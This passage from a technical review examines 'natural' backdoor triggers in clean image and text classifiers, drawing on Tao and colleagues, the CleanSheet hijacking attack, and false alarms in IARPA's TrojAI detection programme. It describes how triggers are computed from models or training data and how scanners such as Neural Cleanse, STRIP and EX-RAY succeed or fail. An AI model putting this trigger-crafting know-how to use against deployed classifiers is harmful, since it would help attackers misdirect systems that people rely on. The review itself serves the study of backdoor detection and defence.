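| II | Slight warping (WaNet) | 31.5 | 19–46 |
| II | Faint noise-like code (invisible) | 95.5 | 73–100 |
| III | Transparent overlay (blend) | 86.4 | 61–100 |
| III | Reflection | 79.7 | 60–92 |
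| III | Stripes (SIG) | 68.7 | 39–86 |
| IV | Photo filter | 68.0 | 30–94 |
| IV | Sunrise style (DFST) | 89.8 | 74–98 |

WaNet is the exception, with triggers that succeeded on just 44.5 percent of pictures on average, even when they had to work on only one source class. Tao and colleagues conclude, plausibly, that clean models have no natural triggers of this type because such twisted lines don't occur in real scenes. In the 2022 version, their searches also recovered working triggers from poisoned models, so the failure on clean models probably isn't just due to a weak search. If the result holds for other datasets, a strong warping trigger would be better evidence of tampering than a strong patch.

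All 14 text classifiers also had triggers of ten words or fewer with success rates above 80 percent. In one film-review classifier, the single word "tomatoes" changed the label of about 90 percent of the test reviews from positive to negative.

Tao and colleagues also ran three existing scanners on the downloaded models. Neural Cleanse found 24 natural triggers, Pixel found 65, and ABS, which raises the activity of individual units to see whether they push the model towards one class, found 53. The gap between 65 and 315 is mostly because these scanners look only for patches. Pixel's better optimizer finds planted triggers that Neural Cleanse misses, but it also found almost three times as many natural ones.

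Tao and colleagues counted patterns that worked, whether or not they were outliers, so none of these counts is a false alarm rate. A model in which every class has a small natural trigger could pass the anomaly test.

### Triggers too large to be surprising

The composite triggers show how loose the definition can be. They replace half of a picture with part of a picture from another class, and Tao and colleagues call their near-perfect success "not surprising". A person might classify a picture that is half airplane as an airplane, which would violate the fourth property. The trigger still qualifies because a distance limit replaces human judgement, and for this attack the limit is 50 percent of the picture. Under a limit that high, nearly any accurate classifier counts as having a backdoor.

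The overlays have a milder form of the same problem. A planted overlay may make up 20 percent of the mixed picture, so it can change a pixel value by up to 51 of 255 levels. That is about six times the cap under which universal perturbations did poorly in the Pixel experiments, so the 86 percent result for overlays mainly reflects the looser cap.

The definition hardly separates backdoors with dynamic or input-aware triggers from ordinary adversarial examples. It requires a single transformation $g$, but $g$ can be a neural network that generates a different pattern for each image. A network trained to produce adversarial changes tailored to each image also meets that requirement.

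The finding is nontrivial for fixed patches because they have to be small and identical on every picture, and a patch of 22 by 22 pixels is very unlikely to change what a person sees. For the best target class, the patches still worked on at least 76 percent of pictures in all 20 CIFAR-10 models and on more than 80 percent in almost all of the ImageNet models. All of these models were convolutional networks, the standard design before vision transformers. The natural patches that TrojAI researchers found in clean models were weaker, so the rates may not carry over to every kind of task.

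### Triggers computed from the training data

Tao and colleagues assume that the attacker has a copy of the model. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Hijacking Attacks against Neural Networks by Analyzing Training Data* that some of the training data can be enough to find a trigger. Their attack, CleanSheet, doesn't alter the data or query the model.

Their reasoning treats clean pictures as if they were poison. Describe a picture by how strongly it shows the features of each class. A poisoned picture shows its own class with strength 1 and the trigger with some strength $\delta>1$, and its label is the target class $t$. A clean picture of class $t$ shows another class only faintly, with strength $\eta_0<1$, and its own class with strength 1. Dividing by $\eta_0$ gives it the same form as the poisoned picture:

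$$(\eta_0,\,1,\dots)\;=\;\eta_0\cdot\Big(1,\ \tfrac1{\eta_0},\dots\Big),\qquad \tfrac1{\eta_0}>1 .$$

So in both cases the model learns that one set of features outweighs the rest, and the strongest features of class $t$ can serve as a trigger. This is an analogy more than a proof, because it assumes that multiplying all feature strengths by the same number leaves the decision unchanged, which isn't generally true of deep networks.

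The experiments don't depend on the analogy. Ge and colleagues trained substitute networks of four designs, searched for a single pattern that worked on all of them, and applied it to 79 clean target models. The average success rates were 98.7 percent on CIFAR-10, 97.5 percent on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), 91.8 percent on German traffic signs and 95.0 percent on house numbers.

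The 70.3 percent they report for ImageNet isn't comparable, because an attack counts as a success whenever the target is among the model's five highest-scoring classes. If the target must be the highest-scoring class, their results for the 15 networks average about 43 percent. They used only about a tenth of the ImageNet training data, though, and the trigger also worked on pictures of classes missing from that tenth.

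Ge and colleagues also tested perception stability on people, which Tao and colleagues did not, by showing 50 triggered pictures to 20 volunteers. With the trigger at full strength, the volunteers named the correct class 94 percent of the time but judged 43 percent of the pictures abnormal. Fading the trigger to 60 percent strength cut the share judged abnormal to 11 percent, but also lowered the average success rate on CIFAR-10 to about 75 percent. At least for these small pictures, a strong natural trigger can leave human recognition almost intact.

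### Why clean models have triggers

Tao and colleagues think the training data are the main cause. They computed triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks of different designs and tried them on five others. Most succeeded on more than 70 percent of pictures. They also trained three models on random 80 percent samples of the data and computed a patch for each. All three patches were mostly blue, and each worked on 81 to 96 percent of pictures in the other two models.

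The second experiment is weaker than it looks, because two random samples of that size share about 80 percent of their pictures. Ge and colleagues tested CleanSheet with target and substitute models trained on separate halves of the data, and the triggers still worked on 93.9 percent of pictures for CIFAR-10 and 75.8 percent for CIFAR-100. The models therefore don't need to have seen the same pictures for the triggers to work. But both halves come from the same collection, so they share any biases its makers introduced.

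Transfer alone doesn't prove that the data cause the weakness. Networks of similar design could share a weakness for reasons unrelated to the data, and Tao and colleagues found signs of this. Triggers computed on two networks of one family usually worked better within that family than outside it.

The clearest sign came from comparing ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with a vision transformer, a newer design that divides the picture into squares and learns how they relate. Tao and colleagues trained the transformer on CIFAR-10. Triggers computed on ResNet-50 rarely worked on the transformer, but one trigger computed on the transformer succeeded on 80.4 percent of pictures on that model and 72.4 percent on ResNet-50. The transformer's trigger contained recognizable features of the target class, while ResNet-50's looked like random pixels.

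When a suspicious pattern is tested on a clean model, that model should at least have the same design as the suspect one. Otherwise, a natural pattern from a ResNet may fail on a transformer and look planted. The comparison involved only one transformer and one small dataset, so we can't tell from it how common such failures are.

Tao and colleagues also retrained a ResNet-18 with different settings and tested the old triggers on the new models. Smaller batches (fewer pictures per training step) lowered the success rates by around 20 percentage points. The number of passes through the data, the learning rate and the weight penalty made little difference. Most triggers kept a success rate of around 50 percent or more. The experiment tested only the old triggers, so a model on which they fail may still have new ones.

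Research on language models that analyse program code suggests that natural triggers depend on both the data and the way models combine features. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) found that these triggers transferred better between models fine-tuned on the same dataset, which points to bias in the data. But words with unusual distributions in the dataset had little effect when used as triggers by themselves. The paper suggests that such words may have to appear in particular combinations.

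The two groups working on images disagree about what the triggers consist of. Tao and colleagues suspect "low-level spurious features", which correlate with a class in the dataset but are unrelated to the object. Ge and colleagues believe they have extracted "robust features", such as an elephant's ears and trunk, that any good classifier should use. In the TrojAI final report, Reese and colleagues say the triggers may reflect either erroneous features or some other brittleness in the model.

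Part of the disagreement probably comes from the search methods. CleanSheet searches for a pattern that works on several networks, which favours features they all learn. Its triggers show parts of the target object. A search on a single network can also exploit that network's peculiarities. The random-looking ResNet-50 pattern and the recognizable transformer pattern suggest that clean models have both kinds of trigger.

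### Which defences help

Defences designed for planted triggers mostly failed against natural ones. STRIP blends each input with many clean pictures and flags it if the model keeps giving the same answer, as it tends to when a planted trigger is present. When Tao and colleagues set STRIP to reject 1 percent of clean pictures, it missed at least 20 percent of the pictures with universal patches on 16 of 20 ImageNet models. Against CleanSheet on CIFAR-10, it missed 98.3 percent of triggered pictures on average. Both groups attribute these failures to natural triggers using features the model also needs for ordinary pictures.

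Fine-pruning, which removes units that ordinary pictures hardly use, made almost no difference to natural patches. Tao and colleagues computed new triggers after the pruning, which is a more demanding test than checking whether the old trigger still works. Researchers often use only the easier test on repairs of planted backdoors, so the two kinds of result aren't directly comparable.

Sun and colleagues' method smooths a model so that a person can spot trigger-like patches. When Tao and colleagues applied it to a clean ImageNet model, the resulting patches worked on only about 2 percent of pictures. They present this as a failure to find natural triggers, but it could be an advantage for an auditor, who needs a method that finds planted triggers and overlooks natural ones. The two groups' rates can't be compared fairly, though, because Tao and colleagues tested a single model with 1,000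 classes, while Sun and colleagues' poisoned ImageNet models had two or five.

Adversarial training helped but reduced accuracy. Tao and colleagues downloaded five ResNet-50 networks trained to withstand perturbations of different strengths. Natural patches within the size limit still worked on more than 70 percent of pictures when the adversarial training was weak. With the strongest training, the patches had to be larger than the limit, but the model's accuracy was 56.1 percent, compared with 75.8 percent for an ordinary model. Stronger training did not consistently help against feature-space triggers, whose success rate was 20 percent at one strength and 60 percent at a higher one.

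Ge and colleagues are more optimistic about adversarial training. On seven adversarially trained CIFAR-100 networks, CleanSheet succeeded on only 6 to 34 percent of pictures. But they generated its triggers using ordinary substitute networks, while Tao and colleagues searched each adversarially trained network directly. Adversarial training may therefore do more to stop triggers from transferring than to remove them. The seven networks were also only 57 to 69 percent accurate.

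The most promising defence was hardening, in which the trainer repeatedly computes new triggers for the model and retrains it to classify the triggered pictures correctly. This is adversarial training against triggers instead of small changes made for each picture. Tao and colleagues tried it on one CIFAR-10 model.

| | Before hardening (%) | Hardened against patches (%) | Hardened against feature-space triggers (%) |
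|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean pictures | 93.1 | 91.0 | 92.0 |
| Fixed patch | 95.0 | 26.9 | 82.1 |
| Dynamic patch | 75.4 | 11.5 | 52.9 |
| Composite | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Photo filter | 47.6 | 35.9 | 0.0 |
| Sunrise style | 89.9 | 73.3 | 35.8 |

Hardening against patches made patches much less effective and lowered accuracy by 2 points. This small loss supports the view that many natural patches use features the model can do without. The composite trigger kept working throughout, as expected if half an airplane is good evidence of an airplane. Neither kind of hardening gave much protection against the other kind of trigger. The 2022 version claimed that hardening can remove the vulnerabilities it studied. The 2024 version says only that hardening might remove them to some extent, which fits the table better.

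### Universal patches under another name?

Both versions of the study discuss how these triggers resemble universal perturbations. In 2022, Tao and colleagues acknowledged that both are exploitable weaknesses in normally trained models and work on many inputs. They said a universal perturbation differs in that it has no particular target class, changes only the input itself, and has a size limit that applies to the largest change to any pixel. They therefore considered the concept too narrow to cover patches, warps and composites.

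That is true of the 2016 perturbations but not of later ones. The 2024 version cites two works for its description, and one of them, by Benz and colleagues, has "targeted" in its title. The 2024 paper does not cite the 2017 toaster patch, which is both targeted and conspicuous. The natural patches in Class I are targeted universal patches, and the fixed overlays in Class III are targeted universal perturbations with a loose cap on their size.

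The reply is more convincing for Class IV. A photo filter changes each picture differently, so one fixed array of pixel changes can't represent it. Tao and colleagues also used their definition to find a new kind of trigger, so their framework is more than a new name for an old attack. This trigger makes a fixed change to a picture's spatial frequencies, which no published attack in their collection had done. It worked on 89.4 percent of pictures on average across 20 clean CIFAR-10 models.

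Ge and colleagues defend the distinction by comparing the attacks directly. On models not used to create the attacks, two universal perturbation methods succeeded on 30 and 38 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures, while CleanSheet succeeded on 98 percent. They attribute the gap to the features each attack uses, arguing that the tight cap on the size of universal perturbations forces them to rely on peculiarities of one network.

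In another experiment, they removed the two training techniques that make a CleanSheet trigger work across several networks. The trigger then succeeded on only 25 to 53 percent of pictures in four CIFAR-10 networks, which is not far from the success rate of the universal perturbations. With both techniques, it succeeded on 93 to 99 percent in the same networks. So most of the advantage seems to come from how CleanSheet computes its trigger, and the comparison doesn't show that the trigger is a different kind of thing from a universal perturbation.

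Researchers knew by 2017 that targeted universal patches work on clean models. Later work shows how small these patches can be, how many ordinary models have them, and how well they transfer to models the attacker has never seen.

### Can there be a backdoor that nobody made?

One argument for calling these triggers backdoors is that the effect on the user is the same whether or not someone planted them. Someone who has only the finished model can also apply a definition based on behaviour, whereas a definition based on intent requires knowing the model's history, which may be unavailable. Researchers already use the word broadly. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026), for instance, calls its method a backdoor attack although the attacker alters neither the training data nor the weights.

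The software comparison that Tao and colleagues use to justify their definition supports the word "vulnerability" instead. Programmers use that word for a flaw that attackers can exploit, and usually reserve "backdoor" for a way in that somebody built. Wang and Zhao's requirement that a trigger have little effect on a clean model would also exclude natural triggers, which work on clean models.

Another objection is practical, since the two cases need different remedies. If a supplier planted the trigger, the buyer can remove it by having someone trustworthy train a new model on clean data. If the trigger is natural, this may not help. In the retraining experiments, most old triggers still worked on around half of the pictures or more, even though the new models were as clean as the old one. The buyer would need to harden the model or use different data. If a report uses only the word "backdoor",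 the buyer can't tell which remedy to use, and an honest supplier may be accused.

The word "natural" is also ambiguous. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, use "natural backdoor" for a backdoor that does require poisoning. They wanted to study triggers that are real objects, such as a pair of jeans, without photographing thousands of scenes. An earlier collection of about 3,000 such photographs had taken months to assemble. So they searched ImageNet and Open Images, another large photo collection, for objects that often appear alongside many other objects.

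The researchers represented each dataset as a network of objects, in which the strength of a link is the number of pictures that show both objects. An object with many strong links is a candidate trigger. In Open Images, for example, jeans are a candidate because they often appear with skateboards, guitars and motorcycles. The pictures with jeans occur naturally in the dataset, but the researchers still had to plant the backdoor by giving those pictures a false label and training a model on them.

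## False alarms and natural triggers in the TrojAI programme

Natural triggers are common in downloaded models, but we can't infer from this how often detectors mistake a clean model for a poisoned one. The largest body of evidence on these false alarms comes from TrojAI, which IARPA announced in February 2019 and started in 2020. In the programme's final report of January 2026, Reese and colleagues devote a chapter to clean models that looked poisoned. The chapter contains a count of false alarms, an experiment with optimized patches and a proposed score for spurious features.

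### Secret test sets

IARPA wanted to check finished models from outside suppliers, so the detectors had to work without the training data. Evaluation teams led by NIST, the US standards institute, trained 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them poisoned. They grouped the models into rounds, most with a single task. Contracted research teams developed detectors on a public set of models labelled as clean or poisoned, while NIST kept the test set secret. The teams submitted their detectors to NIST, which ran them on machines without an internet connection. Later rounds had fewer public models, in some cases only one clean and one poisoned, so that detectors couldn't rely on having many examples.

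For each model, a detector returned a probability $q$ that the model was poisoned. The programme first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which gives a penalty of $-\log q$ for a poisoned model and $-\log(1-q)$ for a clean one. The penalty for a clean model is 6.9 when $q$ is 0.999 but only 2.3 when $q$ is 0.9, so teams learned to avoid extreme values. In Round 12, one team got the best score by giving every model either 0 or 0.92, although another of its submissions separated clean from poisoned models better. The programme later made AUROC its main measure. The best trigger-inversion methods had AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.93 in the first four image rounds. Neither measure shows how many clean models a detector would report as poisoned.

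False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. A badly trained model that keeps confusing two classes can look as if it has a backdoor. Reese and colleagues write that adversarial examples, including universal perturbations, also confound detection because they behave much like triggers. The evaluators therefore tried to make all models accurate and robust to adversarial changes, so that planted triggers would stand out.

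### Clean models that fooled half the teams

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, one of the evaluation teams, looked for clean models that many detectors got wrong. They took the best detector each team submitted in a round and counted a probability above 0.5 as an alarm. They called a clean model a "natural vulnerability candidate" if at least half of the teams misjudged it. The table combines the researchers' counts with the tasks and dates in NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation*.

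| Round | Task | Year | Clean models | Candidates | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Image classification | 2020 | 50 | 7 | 14 |
| 2 | Image classification | 2020 | 72 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | Image classification | 2020 | 144 | 11 | 8 |
| 4 | Image classification | 2021 | 144 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | Sentiment of texts | 2021 | 252 | 36 | 14 |
| 6 | Sentiment of texts | 2021 | 240 | 16 | 7 |
| 7 | Finding names in texts | 2021 | 192 | 8 | 4 |
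| 8 | Answering questions | 2021 | 180 | 7 | 4 |
| 9 | Language tasks | 2022 | 216 | 22 | 10 |
| 10 | Object detection | 2022 | 72 | 8 | 11 |
| 11 | Image classification | 2022 | 108 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | PDF malware | 2022 | 60 | 2 | 3 |

Over all twelve rounds, 126 of 1,730 clean models (7.3 percent) were candidates. This differs from any particular detector's false alarm rate because it excludes clean models that only one team out of five wrongly flagged. The researchers also used only each team's best submission, so typical submissions may have done worse.

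The number of teams also matters. In a separate analysis, Reese and colleagues found usable detectors from three teams in Round 3 but only two in Round 6. If the Round 6 count came from those same two teams, a mistake by either one was enough to make a model a candidate.

Some detectors also looked for unusual statistics in the model's weights instead of searching for triggers, and this method can flag a model that has no natural trigger. The candidates are therefore worth examining for natural triggers, but their number doesn't show that any of them has one.

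### What the misjudged models had in common

The researchers then checked whether the candidates differed from other clean models in how the evaluators had trained them. For a numerical setting such as the number of classes, let $F_C$ be the cumulative distribution of its values among the candidates. They drew $N=10{,}000$ random subsets $R_1,\dots,R_N$ of the same size from the clean models and computed the average distance

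$$d_C=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ \max_x\big|F_C(x)-F_{R_j}(x)\big|.$$

They compared each random subset with all the others in the same way. If $d_C$ was larger than 95 percent of the random subsets' distances, they treated the setting as significantly different. For settings with no numerical order, such as the choice of dataset, they compared the share of models in each category instead.

In Round 4, only the strength of adversarial training passed this test. The candidates were more often trained with the largest permitted perturbation, though many other models trained with large perturbations caused no problems. This result is weak on its own because the round had only six candidates and the researchers tested many settings. With 20 independent settings and a 95 percent threshold, we would expect one to pass by chance.

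Round 5 had more candidates (36) and gave a similar result. Stronger adversarial training was again more common among them. Half came from models trained on Amazon grocery reviews, although the round used 11 datasets. In Rounds 6 and 9, the candidates also tended to come from a particular dataset. Reese and colleagues give two possible explanations. The dataset may lead models to develop natural weaknesses, or its texts may differ so much from the others that detectors perform badly on any model trained on them. These alarms would be evidence of natural triggers only if the first explanation is correct.

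None of the patterns appeared in every round. Reese and colleagues warn that certain settings only raise the chance of a false alarm. They say they haven't shown a causal link or confirmed that any candidate has a natural vulnerability.

### Adversarial training can work both ways

The link with adversarial training is surprising because the evaluators wanted robust models partly to make planted triggers easier to distinguish from adversarial examples. Stronger training should therefore have led to fewer false alarms. NIST's *Round 3 Test Dataset* describes all 288 test models in that round as adversarially trained, yet 8 percent of the clean ones became candidates.

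A second analysis linked adversarial training to how well detectors recognized poisoned models. The researchers applied Tetrad, a program that looks for possible causal relations in data, to Rounds 4 and 6. In Round 4, the effect looked small and irregular. The evaluators had set the number of adversarial training iterations at three levels, and poisoned models at the middle level seemed easiest to detect. Reese and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may have made planted triggers harder for inversion methods to find, but they didn't test this.

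Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) found in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* that adversarial training can make backdoors easier to plant. They added a small square to training pictures of the target class and left the labels correct. This is a weak attack because the model can learn to recognize those pictures without using the square. On ImageNet, the trigger succeeded on 3.9 percent of pictures after ordinary training and 65.4 percent after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the rate rose from 64.1 to 99.9 percent.

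Weng and colleagues argue that this happens because adversarial training pushes a model away from faint pixel patterns and towards features that people can also see, such as a conspicuous square that always appears with the same class. But this doesn't explain all their results, because a much subtler trigger, which removed the blue from a small area, also worked better after adversarial training.

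The NeurIPS meta-review of *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020) favoured the narrower claim that robust models are more likely to pick up triggers that agree with the label, because they rely on different features. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) later trained models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against several kinds of perturbation. It found that adversarial training can protect against backdoors if the perturbations used in training suit the attack. So adversarial training does not always strengthen backdoors.

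Weng and colleagues also found that robust models may be easier to repair. They used Neural Cleanse to recover a complex trigger from CIFAR-10 models and retrained the models to ignore it. In a normally trained model, the planted trigger's success rate fell from 99.7 to 39.3 percent. In an adversarially trained model, it fell from 92.7 to 1.2 percent. If anything, this is evidence against the idea that adversarial training hides triggers from inversion methods. But adversarial training may not explain the whole difference, because the first model learned the trigger from pictures with false labels and the second from pictures with correct ones.

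Weng and colleagues didn't measure false alarms on clean models, so none of this explains the false alarms in TrojAI. One possible explanation is that adversarial training makes models less accurate. In their ImageNet experiment, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 72.4 to 55.5 percent. Reese and colleagues report that many false alarms in TrojAI were triggered by ordinary classification errors, so robust models may have caused more false alarms because they make more of these errors. Testing this would require comparing clean models with the same accuracy but different amounts of adversarial training.

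### Patches on made-up traffic signs

The researchers used Round 11 to look for natural triggers directly. NIST's *image-classification-sep2022* says the models classify invented traffic signs, which the evaluators had pasted onto photographs of roads. The models used three network designs and had up to about 130 classes. The poisoned models had one, two or four triggers, either coloured polygons or photo filters.

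For each model, the researchers optimized a patch to make the model consistently misclassify signs of one randomly chosen class. They inserted the patches at the same stage of creating each picture as the planted polygons, after pasting the sign onto the road but before the final image processing, to make the two comparable. They repeated the search from five random starting points and recorded the median and highest success rates for each model.

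| Position | Size of patch | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Top right corner | 48 × 48 pixels (3.5% of the picture) | Consistently high |
| Top right corner | 32 × 32 pixels (1.6%) | Slightly lower, more variation between models |
| Top right corner | 16 × 16 pixels (0.4%) | Median usually below 20%, but high in some models |
| On the sign | 50–75% of the sign | Mostly high, more variation than for the largest corner patch |
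| On the sign | 35–50% of the sign | Lower, with still more variation |
| On the sign | 5–15% of the sign, like the planted polygons | Higher on average than the smallest corner patch |

Success rates were similar for clean and poisoned models, and on average slightly lower for the poisoned ones. The one exception was with small and medium patches on the sign, where some poisoned models had very high success rates that clean models didn't reach.

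The researchers examined the small patches that succeeded on more than 80 percent of pictures in poisoned models. When the starting class had a planted trigger, 73 percent of the patches moved signs to the same class as that trigger did, and most of these also looked like the planted polygon. In one model, a patch on the sign had the same effect as a planted photo filter, although the two looked nothing alike. When the starting class had no planted trigger, 18 percent of the patches moved signs to another trigger's target class.

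These patches had activated the backdoor, so the researchers excluded every patch that shared a starting class or a target class with a planted trigger. The remaining patches had about the same distribution of success rates in clean and poisoned models, so poisoning did not make the models noticeably more vulnerable to patches unrelated to the planted triggers. By contrast, the patches that Sun and colleagues made by hand rarely worked on clean models, but most of them shared the planted trigger's colours, so they would probably have counted as recovered triggers here.

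To test whether any patch would work, the researchers replaced the optimized patches with black patches, random noise and traffic signs the model had not learned. In the corner of the picture, black patches and noise had no effect at any size, and the unfamiliar signs did much worse than the optimized patches. On the sign itself, all three worked somewhat when they were large, presumably because they hid much of the sign. At the smallest size, success rates for noise and unfamiliar signs almost always stayed below 10 percent, while black patches occasionally did better. Optimized patches were always the most effective, so their success depended on the pattern and not just on covering part of the picture.

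### How much weaker the natural triggers were

Reese and colleagues conclude that natural triggers exist in these models but are weaker than planted ones, which the evaluators designed to work nearly 100 percent of the time. They support this with an upper limit of 80 percent, but the sentence that states it seems to contain a mistake. It applies the limit to small patches on the sign that share a starting or target class with a planted trigger, which they had just found to exceed 80 percent. The limit was probably meant for patches that share neither class.

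Even that reading doesn't fit perfectly. If only 18 percent of the strong patches from trigger-free classes led to a planted target, the other 82 percent shared no class with a planted trigger and still exceeded 80 percent. The figures could be compatible if the limit refers to the median of five attempts and the 18 percent to single attempts, or if the 18 percent also covers weaker patches. The exact limit is therefore unreliable, and the comparison of the distributions is better evidence, since only poisoned models had the long tail of very successful small patches.

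Reese and colleagues also conclude that natural vulnerabilities didn't appear to distort the programme's scores. This is plausible for Round 11, but that round was poorly suited to testing the idea. The stated aim was to test whether clean models with strong natural triggers cause more false alarms. In Round 11, only one of 108 clean models was wrongly flagged by at least half the teams, which left very little data for a correlation, and the chapter doesn't report one. The experiment can't explain why 14 percent of the clean models in Round 5 and 11 percent in Round 10 were candidates.

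Comparing natural patches with planted triggers also makes detection look easier than it is, because a detector has only the pattern its own search recovers, which may work less well than the planted trigger. Researchers at Purdue University found this problem while developing ODSCAN, a trigger-inversion scanner for TrojAI's object-detection rounds. Adversarial patches in clean models could succeed more than 50 percent of the time, while the patterns recovered from poisoned models often succeeded only 50 to 70 percent of the time. Success rates alone couldn't separate the two, so ODSCAN also uses the model's confidence in the objects it detects. ODSCAN's average detection accuracy on 594 models was 0.94, compared with 0.61 for scanners adapted from image classification.

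### Why the patches look weaker than those in downloaded models

The weakness of the natural patches in Round 11 seems to conflict with the results of Tao and colleagues, whose small VGG16 patch worked on over 90 percent of ImageNet pictures. Patch size explains part of the conflict. The VGG16 patch covered 0.9 percent of the picture, which puts it between the smallest corner patch in Round 11, which usually failed, and the medium one, which often succeeded. Reese and colleagues base their conclusion mainly on small patches on the sign, because those match the planted polygons. They discount the largest corner patches, arguing that the model treats such a patch as the main sign in the picture.

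In Round 11, the researchers also fixed the patch in a corner or on the sign, whereas the search by Tao and colleagues could find the most effective position and shape. A small corner patch is likely to have little effect on a traffic-sign model, because the model was trained on signs in front of many different road scenes.

Image processing also made the task harder. Tao and colleagues changed the pixels of the final picture, so the model received exactly the pattern they had computed. In Round 11, the patch had to go through the later processing steps with the rest of the picture. The original process included effects such as rain and fog, which an optimizer can't handle directly, so the researchers had to work around them.

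The models' training probably mattered too. The Round 11 models had been adversarially trained to varying degrees, which can weaken small natural patches, while most of the downloaded models had not. NIST had also added trigger-like shapes to the training images of some clean models without changing the labels, which trained those models to ignore such shapes. Hardening has a similar effect, but it uses patterns optimized against the model, so the Round 11 shapes probably gave weaker protection.

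Finally, the models and the choice of classes differed. Invented signs are simpler and more uniform than ImageNet photographs, so the Round 11 models may have learned fewer accidental associations. For the downloaded CIFAR-10 models, Tao and colleagues reported the most successful of several target classes, while the TrojAI researchers chose the starting class at random and also reported the median of five attempts. But the TrojAI patches had to work on only one class of signs, which should have made them more successful than universal patches.

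Nobody has tested these explanations separately. Running the search used by Tao and colleagues on the Round 11 models would show how much the search and the models each contribute. Until then, the TrojAI results are a poor guide to the strength of natural triggers in ordinary downloaded models, which usually lack this special training.

### A score for misleading features

Natural weaknesses can take forms other than a patch. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies aerial photographs. It may learn to associate football pitches with schools, because military bases rarely have them. Someone could then disguise a base by building a pitch on it. The pitch plays a similar role to the tennis ball that Khaddaj and colleagues added to pictures, and a search for small patches would probably miss it.

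To measure such weaknesses, they propose a score based on causal reasoning. Let $Y$ be the true class of a picture, $Z$ a property that shouldn't affect the class, such as the time of day, and $M$ an indicator that is 1 if the model makes a mistake and 0 otherwise. The effect of changing the property from $z'$ to $z$ for pictures of class $y$ is

$$\mathrm{ACE}(z'\to z\mid y)=\mathbb E[M\mid Z=z,\,Y=y]-\mathbb E[M\mid Z=z',\,Y=y].$$

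This is simply the difference between two error rates. It equals the causal effect only if the property is independent of the class and of the other properties. Because error rates from small samples are unreliable, they divide the difference by its estimated standard error:

$$S=\frac{p-p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac1n+\frac1{n'}\right)}}.$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are the measured error rates, $n$ and $n'$ the numbers of pictures, and $p^*$ the error rate for both groups combined. They suggest taking the largest score over all classes and properties as the whole model's vulnerability score.

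They tried the method on a vision transformer that classified satellite images into about 60 kinds of site with 67 percent accuracy. The properties were time of day, month, cloud cover and UTM zone (one of 60 strips of longitude used in mapmaking). For military facilities, the score was −14.3 when they compared pictures taken between 8:00 and 9:00 with all others. It was −15.5 for zones 36 to 40, roughly 30 to 60 degrees east, where the model made significantly *fewer* mistakes than elsewhere.

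These scores are hard to interpret as measures of danger. For the same difference in error rates, $S$ grows in magnitude with the number of pictures. Error rates of 30 and 35 percent give a score of about −0.75 with 100 pictures in each group and −7.5 with 10,000. The researchers also tried many time windows and kept the one with the most extreme score. The windows could start at any hour and last from one to twelve hours, which gives 288 for each class. Some large scores would therefore appear by chance, though chance alone is unlikely to produce −14.3.

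The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Many imaging satellites pass over each place at about the same local time. If the dataset records universal time, the hour of a picture partly indicates its longitude, and the two results for military facilities may reflect the same difference between regions. Military bases may also look different from region to region, so the cause of the errors may be neither the hour nor the longitude.

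Even if real, an effect of this kind wouldn't be a trigger, because a trigger sends pictures to one target class and the score counts any mistake. An attacker also can't change which continent a military base is on. Reese and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. They suggest checking whether models with higher scores cause more false alarms, but they haven't done so yet.

### A blurred line and reliable labels

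The final report's executive summary makes natural triggers sound more disruptive than the chapter does. According to the summary, models often learn wrong shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and attackers may be able to exploit these "natural Trojans" just as they exploit planted triggers. This makes it harder to distinguish a flawed model from a sabotaged one. The chapter concludes that the programme's division into clean and poisoned models held up.

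The two statements are about different problems. The evaluators knew which models they had poisoned, so natural triggers couldn't make their labels wrong. Natural triggers could still have made the scores unfair, because a detector would lose points for finding a real weakness in a clean model. The patch experiment suggests that this wasn't a serious problem in Round 11. The summary is about users, who don't have the labels and may suffer the same harm whether a weakness is natural or planted. Its claim about shortcuts has less experimental support, because the patch study didn't examine shortcuts such as associating cows with grass, and the causal score hasn't been tested as a predictor of attacks or false alarms.

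The closing chapter of the final report overstates TrojAI's progress on false alarms from natural vulnerabilities. Reese and colleagues write there that the programme overcame this problem by using statistical techniques and patch attacks. The studies that used these methods described the problem and looked for possible causes, but they didn't give detectors a way to avoid the false alarms. A few pages later, Reese and colleagues list developing reliable methods for distinguishing planted triggers from natural ones as a task for future research.

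## Tests of methods that separate planted from natural triggers

Several groups have proposed and tested methods for telling planted triggers from natural ones. Pichler and colleagues proved that no method can work against every attack, so each method has to assume that planted triggers have some property that natural ones lack. A method is likely to fail when a planted trigger lacks that property or a natural trigger has it.

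### Comparing the trigger with the difference between two classes

In TrojAI's second round, one clean model had two classes of invented traffic signs, both blue octagons, that differed only in a small symbol at the centre. The scanner ABS found a small pattern that looked like this symbol and made the model classify one sign as the other. Both ABS and Neural Cleanse reported the model as poisoned. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) argued in *EX-RAY* that such a pattern is natural because it consists of the features that distinguish the two classes, whereas a planted trigger should consist mostly of other features.

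Their method, EX-RAY, checks triggers that another scanner has already found. It needs the model's weights and a few clean pictures of each class. Let $V$ be the class the trigger moves pictures out of and $T$ the class it moves them into. EX-RAY splits the network at a late layer, so that $g$ computes a picture's features and $h$ turns the features into a decision. It then looks for the smallest mask $M$, with a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, such that swapping the masked features of two pictures also swaps the decisions:

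$$h\big((1-M)\odot g(x_V)+M\odot g(x_T)\big)=T,\qquad h\big((1-M)\odot g(x_T)+M\odot g(x_V)\big)=V .$$

Liu and colleagues call this symmetric feature differencing. They require the swap to work in both directions because a pattern can cause an error by suppressing the features of $V$ instead of adding those of $T$, which a one-way swap can miss.

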